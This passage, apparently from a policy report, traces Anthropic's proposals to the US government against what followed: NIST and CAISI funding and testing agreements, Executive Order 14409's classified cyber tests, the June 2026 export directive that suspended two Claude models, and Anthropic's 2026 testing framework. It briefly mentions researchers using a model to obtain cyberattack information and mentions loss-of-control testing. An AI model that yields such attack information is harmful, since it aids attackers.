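The earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is more relevant to influence, and its findings are mixed. Some studies find that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Computational studies of large sets of comments find at best weak links between what commenters request and what the rules contain. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. The 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials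 surveyed in another study said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

The survey gives some reason to think officials would notice a proposal as specific as 10^26 operations. But most of this research is about formal rulemaking, where agencies must by law consider comments before issuing a binding rule. OSTP was collecting ideas for a strategy, and the White House wrote the order without publishing a draft for comment. Officials therefore had less need to record which comments persuaded them, and researchers have no draft to compare with the final text.

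Interviews can reveal influence that leaves no written trace. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about how companies shape American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards certain problems or supply the standards and measures that regulators adopt. Thirteen described advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and public hearings. Ten mentioned influence through academics, and nine control over information.

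The figures show how many experts raised each method, not how often it works, and the team interviewed nobody from industry. They support looking for signs of Anthropic's influence beyond the docket, in the May meeting and the July commitments. Supplying the government's default measure of a risky training run would also fit the description of agenda-setting. But Wei and colleagues call the result "regulatory capture" only if it harms the public interest, and they regard some industry participation as desirable because regulators need technical expertise. The reporting rule is hard to call capture by that definition, since its burden fell on the largest developers, including Anthropic. That burden was light at first, because no model that then existed had used enough computing to reach the threshold.

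## What happened to the money, the testing and the research after the order

Of Anthropic's three reported requests, the one for testing got furthest, and the government did least for research. Since August 2024, NIST has had agreements with leading developers to examine their models before release, but participation is voluntary. Congress gave NIST some new money for AI, but the known increase for fiscal 2024 was less than Anthropic asked for.

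### NIST's budget for AI

Anthropic's April 2023 memo was about fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. For that year Congress provided "up to $10 million" to establish an AI Safety Institute at NIST, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First Of Its Kind Funding*. That is at most two-thirds of the $15 million increase Anthropic had sought. The institute did not exist when Anthropic wrote its memo, so this figure does not show what happened to NIST's older AI programmes.

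The Office of Senator Todd Young published a letter asking appropriators for exactly $10 million for the institute. That letter is a more direct source for the sum than Anthropic's proposal, which happened to seek the same amount on top of NIST's own request. Young and three colleagues from both parties then welcomed the money in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

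More than 80 organisations, companies and universities asked Congress to fund NIST's AI request for fiscal 2025 in full, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced. It is unclear how much NIST then received for AI. Its total budget is a poor guide to AI funding because Congress has recently added large earmarks, which are funds that lawmakers direct to particular projects, according to AIP's budget tracker, *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025). The total can therefore rise by hundreds of millions of dollars without any change in AI work.

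The Trump administration requested $831.9 million for NIST in fiscal 2026, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025). Doubleday reports in *Lawmakers boost funding for NIST after proposed cuts* that the administration also proposed eliminating positions, but Congress rejected many of the cuts and gave NIST about $1.85 billion.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the instructions on AI that came with the money. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on the renamed testing institute. The maximum for testing was the same in 2026 as in 2024, although companies had released far more capable models in between. The $55 million is not comparable to Anthropic's $15 million, because Anthropic was asking for an increase and the $55 million is the minimum for all of NIST's AI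 research, old and new.

It is also unclear whether NIST ever got the 22 extra posts. Staff have left the testing body, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The report describes the body as "tiny" and puts its budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

In April 2026, 26 organisations led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked House appropriators to raise NIST's AI funding again for fiscal 2027. Anthropic did not sign, but its co-founder Jack Clark had told a House committee in September 2025 that Congress should pay for more specialists and classified computing at the testing body and give it a permanent basis in law (Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*).

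### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

NIST founded the AI Safety Institute to carry out work under Executive Order 14110. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models before and after public release. According to Waters, in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, the institute would assess the models' capabilities and risks, work on ways to reduce those risks, and join its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback.

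The agreements went further than the order's reporting rule because government testers would examine the models directly. The agreements met the mildest of Anthropic's 2023 proposals, voluntary testing at NIST, but not its later calls for mandatory tests. Clark called the agreement "voluntary" in his answers to Congress.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, withdrawing its instruction to collect reports on large training runs. The institute survived, probably because its money from Congress and its agreements with the companies did not lapse with the order. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which predated the order, also remained in use.

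The institute's survival may have looked uncertain at the time. Six weeks after the revocation, Anthropic (2025) urged the White House to "preserve" it and build on its agreements with companies. The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year.

CAISI's purpose changed too. Clark welcomed a new mandate to test models from foreign adversaries. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Amodei had told senators in 2023 that tests should also cover bias, privacy and loss of control. None of these three topics is on the list, though some could fall under secure deployment.

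CAISI nevertheless kept testing American models. In May 2026 it announced, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* explains that it had also renegotiated the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. In 2023 Anthropic had likewise wanted auditors to have special access.

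The number of evaluations shows that the government built a working test programme, but not that the programme changed any release. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements". Outsiders soon had less information, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

The centre also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

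OSTP has meanwhile gained a direct role in testing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the commerce secretary had invited OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director to manage the centre with him. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre no longer publishes its results, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which side was right.

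### Whether testing is still voluntary

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second way for the government to see models early. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

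The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or government clearance for new models, though Congress could still pass a law requiring one. The order also gives NIST a smaller role than Anthropic wanted in 2023, since NIST's director is only consulted on the design. The classified test is about cyberattacks, whereas Amodei's main worry in 2023 was biological weapons.

The White House finished the voluntary framework on 3 August but did not release the document or say what it would measure or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to classify test questions about hacking, since publishing them could help attackers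 and let developers train their models to pass, but it is harder to see why the scheme's rules should be secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the NSA's role in both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes having the assessments checked under security clearance by federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money. This would take more time and money, but it would allow an outside check without making the test public.

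Later in September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

Yet the government had already shown that it could take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026 it used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI.

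*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the directive followed work by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other capable models could have found the same weakness. It also argued that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). After two weeks of negotiations, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations.

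The government used compulsion, but not through the test against a known threshold that Anthropic had proposed in 2023. It intervened after the model's release, and its letter gave no details of the security concern. A developer could cooperate fully with voluntary testing and still have no way to know whether it would be allowed to keep selling its model.

### Research and academic computing

The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing for academics, also outlasted the order that launched it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 continued the pilot, according to Anthropic, one of its partners. A continued pilot is still less than the lasting public resource that Anthropic supported in 2023.

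The plan also prioritised research into interpretability, keeping AI systems under control and making them harder to manipulate. This is the nearest the government came to Anthropic's 2023 request for interpretability grants. But the plan did not itself appropriate money, and it is unclear how much grant money followed. Executive Order 14409 does mention grants, but for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. It told the White House budget office to look for existing programmes that could fund them.

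### Anthropic's March 2025 filing

In a ten-page letter to OSTP on 6 March 2025, Anthropic pressed the new administration on the 2023 ideas it still thought worthwhile, starting with government testing. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, and it wanted NIST to develop national security evaluations with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. It also wanted the government to have classified computers to run those evaluations on.

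Anthropic offered newer evidence than Amodei had in 2023. Its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was better than earlier ones at supporting parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons even when the malicious intent was obvious.

Anthropic was more cautious about mandatory testing, however, than Amodei had been in his Senate testimony. It said that developers should have to test their models "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather and judge that evidence. Anthropic had recommended a similar order of steps to NTIA in June 2023.

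The letter omits several of the 2023 requests. It gives no figure for NIST's budget, although it asks for more money for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. It does not mention the research resource, grants for interpretability or a registry of training runs.

Most of the letter is about matters that were minor or missing in Anthropic's 2023 documents:

- **Export controls.** Anthropic wanted to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running AI models. It also wanted to lower the number of advanced chips that many other countries could buy without review, then about 1,700, or $40 million worth.
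- **Security at AI companies.** It asked for classified channels between the companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and NIST standards for protecting the computers that train and run models. Amodei had raised the theft of models in 2023, but with less detail.
- **Electricity.** It proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. It expected the training of a single frontier model to need five gigawatts by then.
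- **Economic data.** It suggested that the Census Bureau add questions about AI to its surveys of businesses and of how Americans spend their time.

In the letter, Anthropic also urged the government to use AI wherever its employees process text, images, audio or video. Anthropic sells such systems, so it stood to gain from this proposal, as well as from cheaper power and tighter limits on Chinese competitors.

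The claim that many of the AI Action Plan's recommendations reflect this letter is Anthropic's own. Some of the resemblance may come from how Anthropic worded its summary of the plan. The summary says the White House budget office is to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles", a phrase taken directly from Anthropic's letter.

The overlap Anthropic describes is greatest on power, procurement and government use of AI, which many technology companies wanted. The plan also backed CAISI's testing, as Anthropic had asked. But two of the items Anthropic praised, interpretability research and the research resource, were not in its March letter. They match what Anthropic had said in 2023, so either the administration took them from elsewhere or it had learned of Anthropic's older arguments some other way. Anthropic was disappointed that the plan did little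 to make developers publish their safety tests, and it criticised the administration's recent decision to allow H20 exports.

### The June 2026 call for compulsory tests

By June 2026 Anthropic was again asking for testing to be required by law. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed compulsory third-party testing in a blog post responding to Executive Order 14409. On 10 June, two days before the government's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company published a detailed version of the proposal, its Advanced AI Framework.

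In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one it suggested in 2023, but the financial tests would exempt small companies. Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

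The framework fills gaps in Anthropic's 2023 proposals, which set no date for compulsory outside testing. Developers would have six months from the law's enactment to start engaging an independent evaluator, though Anthropic acknowledges that there is still no mature supply of evaluators. The evaluator would see an unredacted copy of the developer's risk report and publish a review of it. The framework would also bar evaluators from having a financial stake in the developer, and it suggests assigning them at random so that companies cannot pick the most lenient.

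Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strict as the framework. Six days earlier, a Republican and a Democrat in the House had released a draft bill that combined rules for frontier AI with a three-year block on state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because of the block on state laws.

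Anthropic is least definite about enforcement. It says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it offers several options and would let policymakers start with a lighter one. In one version, an agency could fine a developer or bar it from releasing more models, but only for specified violations, such as skipping the independent evaluation or releasing a model that evaluators found too dangerous. The agency might also have to go to court first. Amodei had suggested NIST as overseer in 2023, but the framework's rules for developers refer only to an "Agency".
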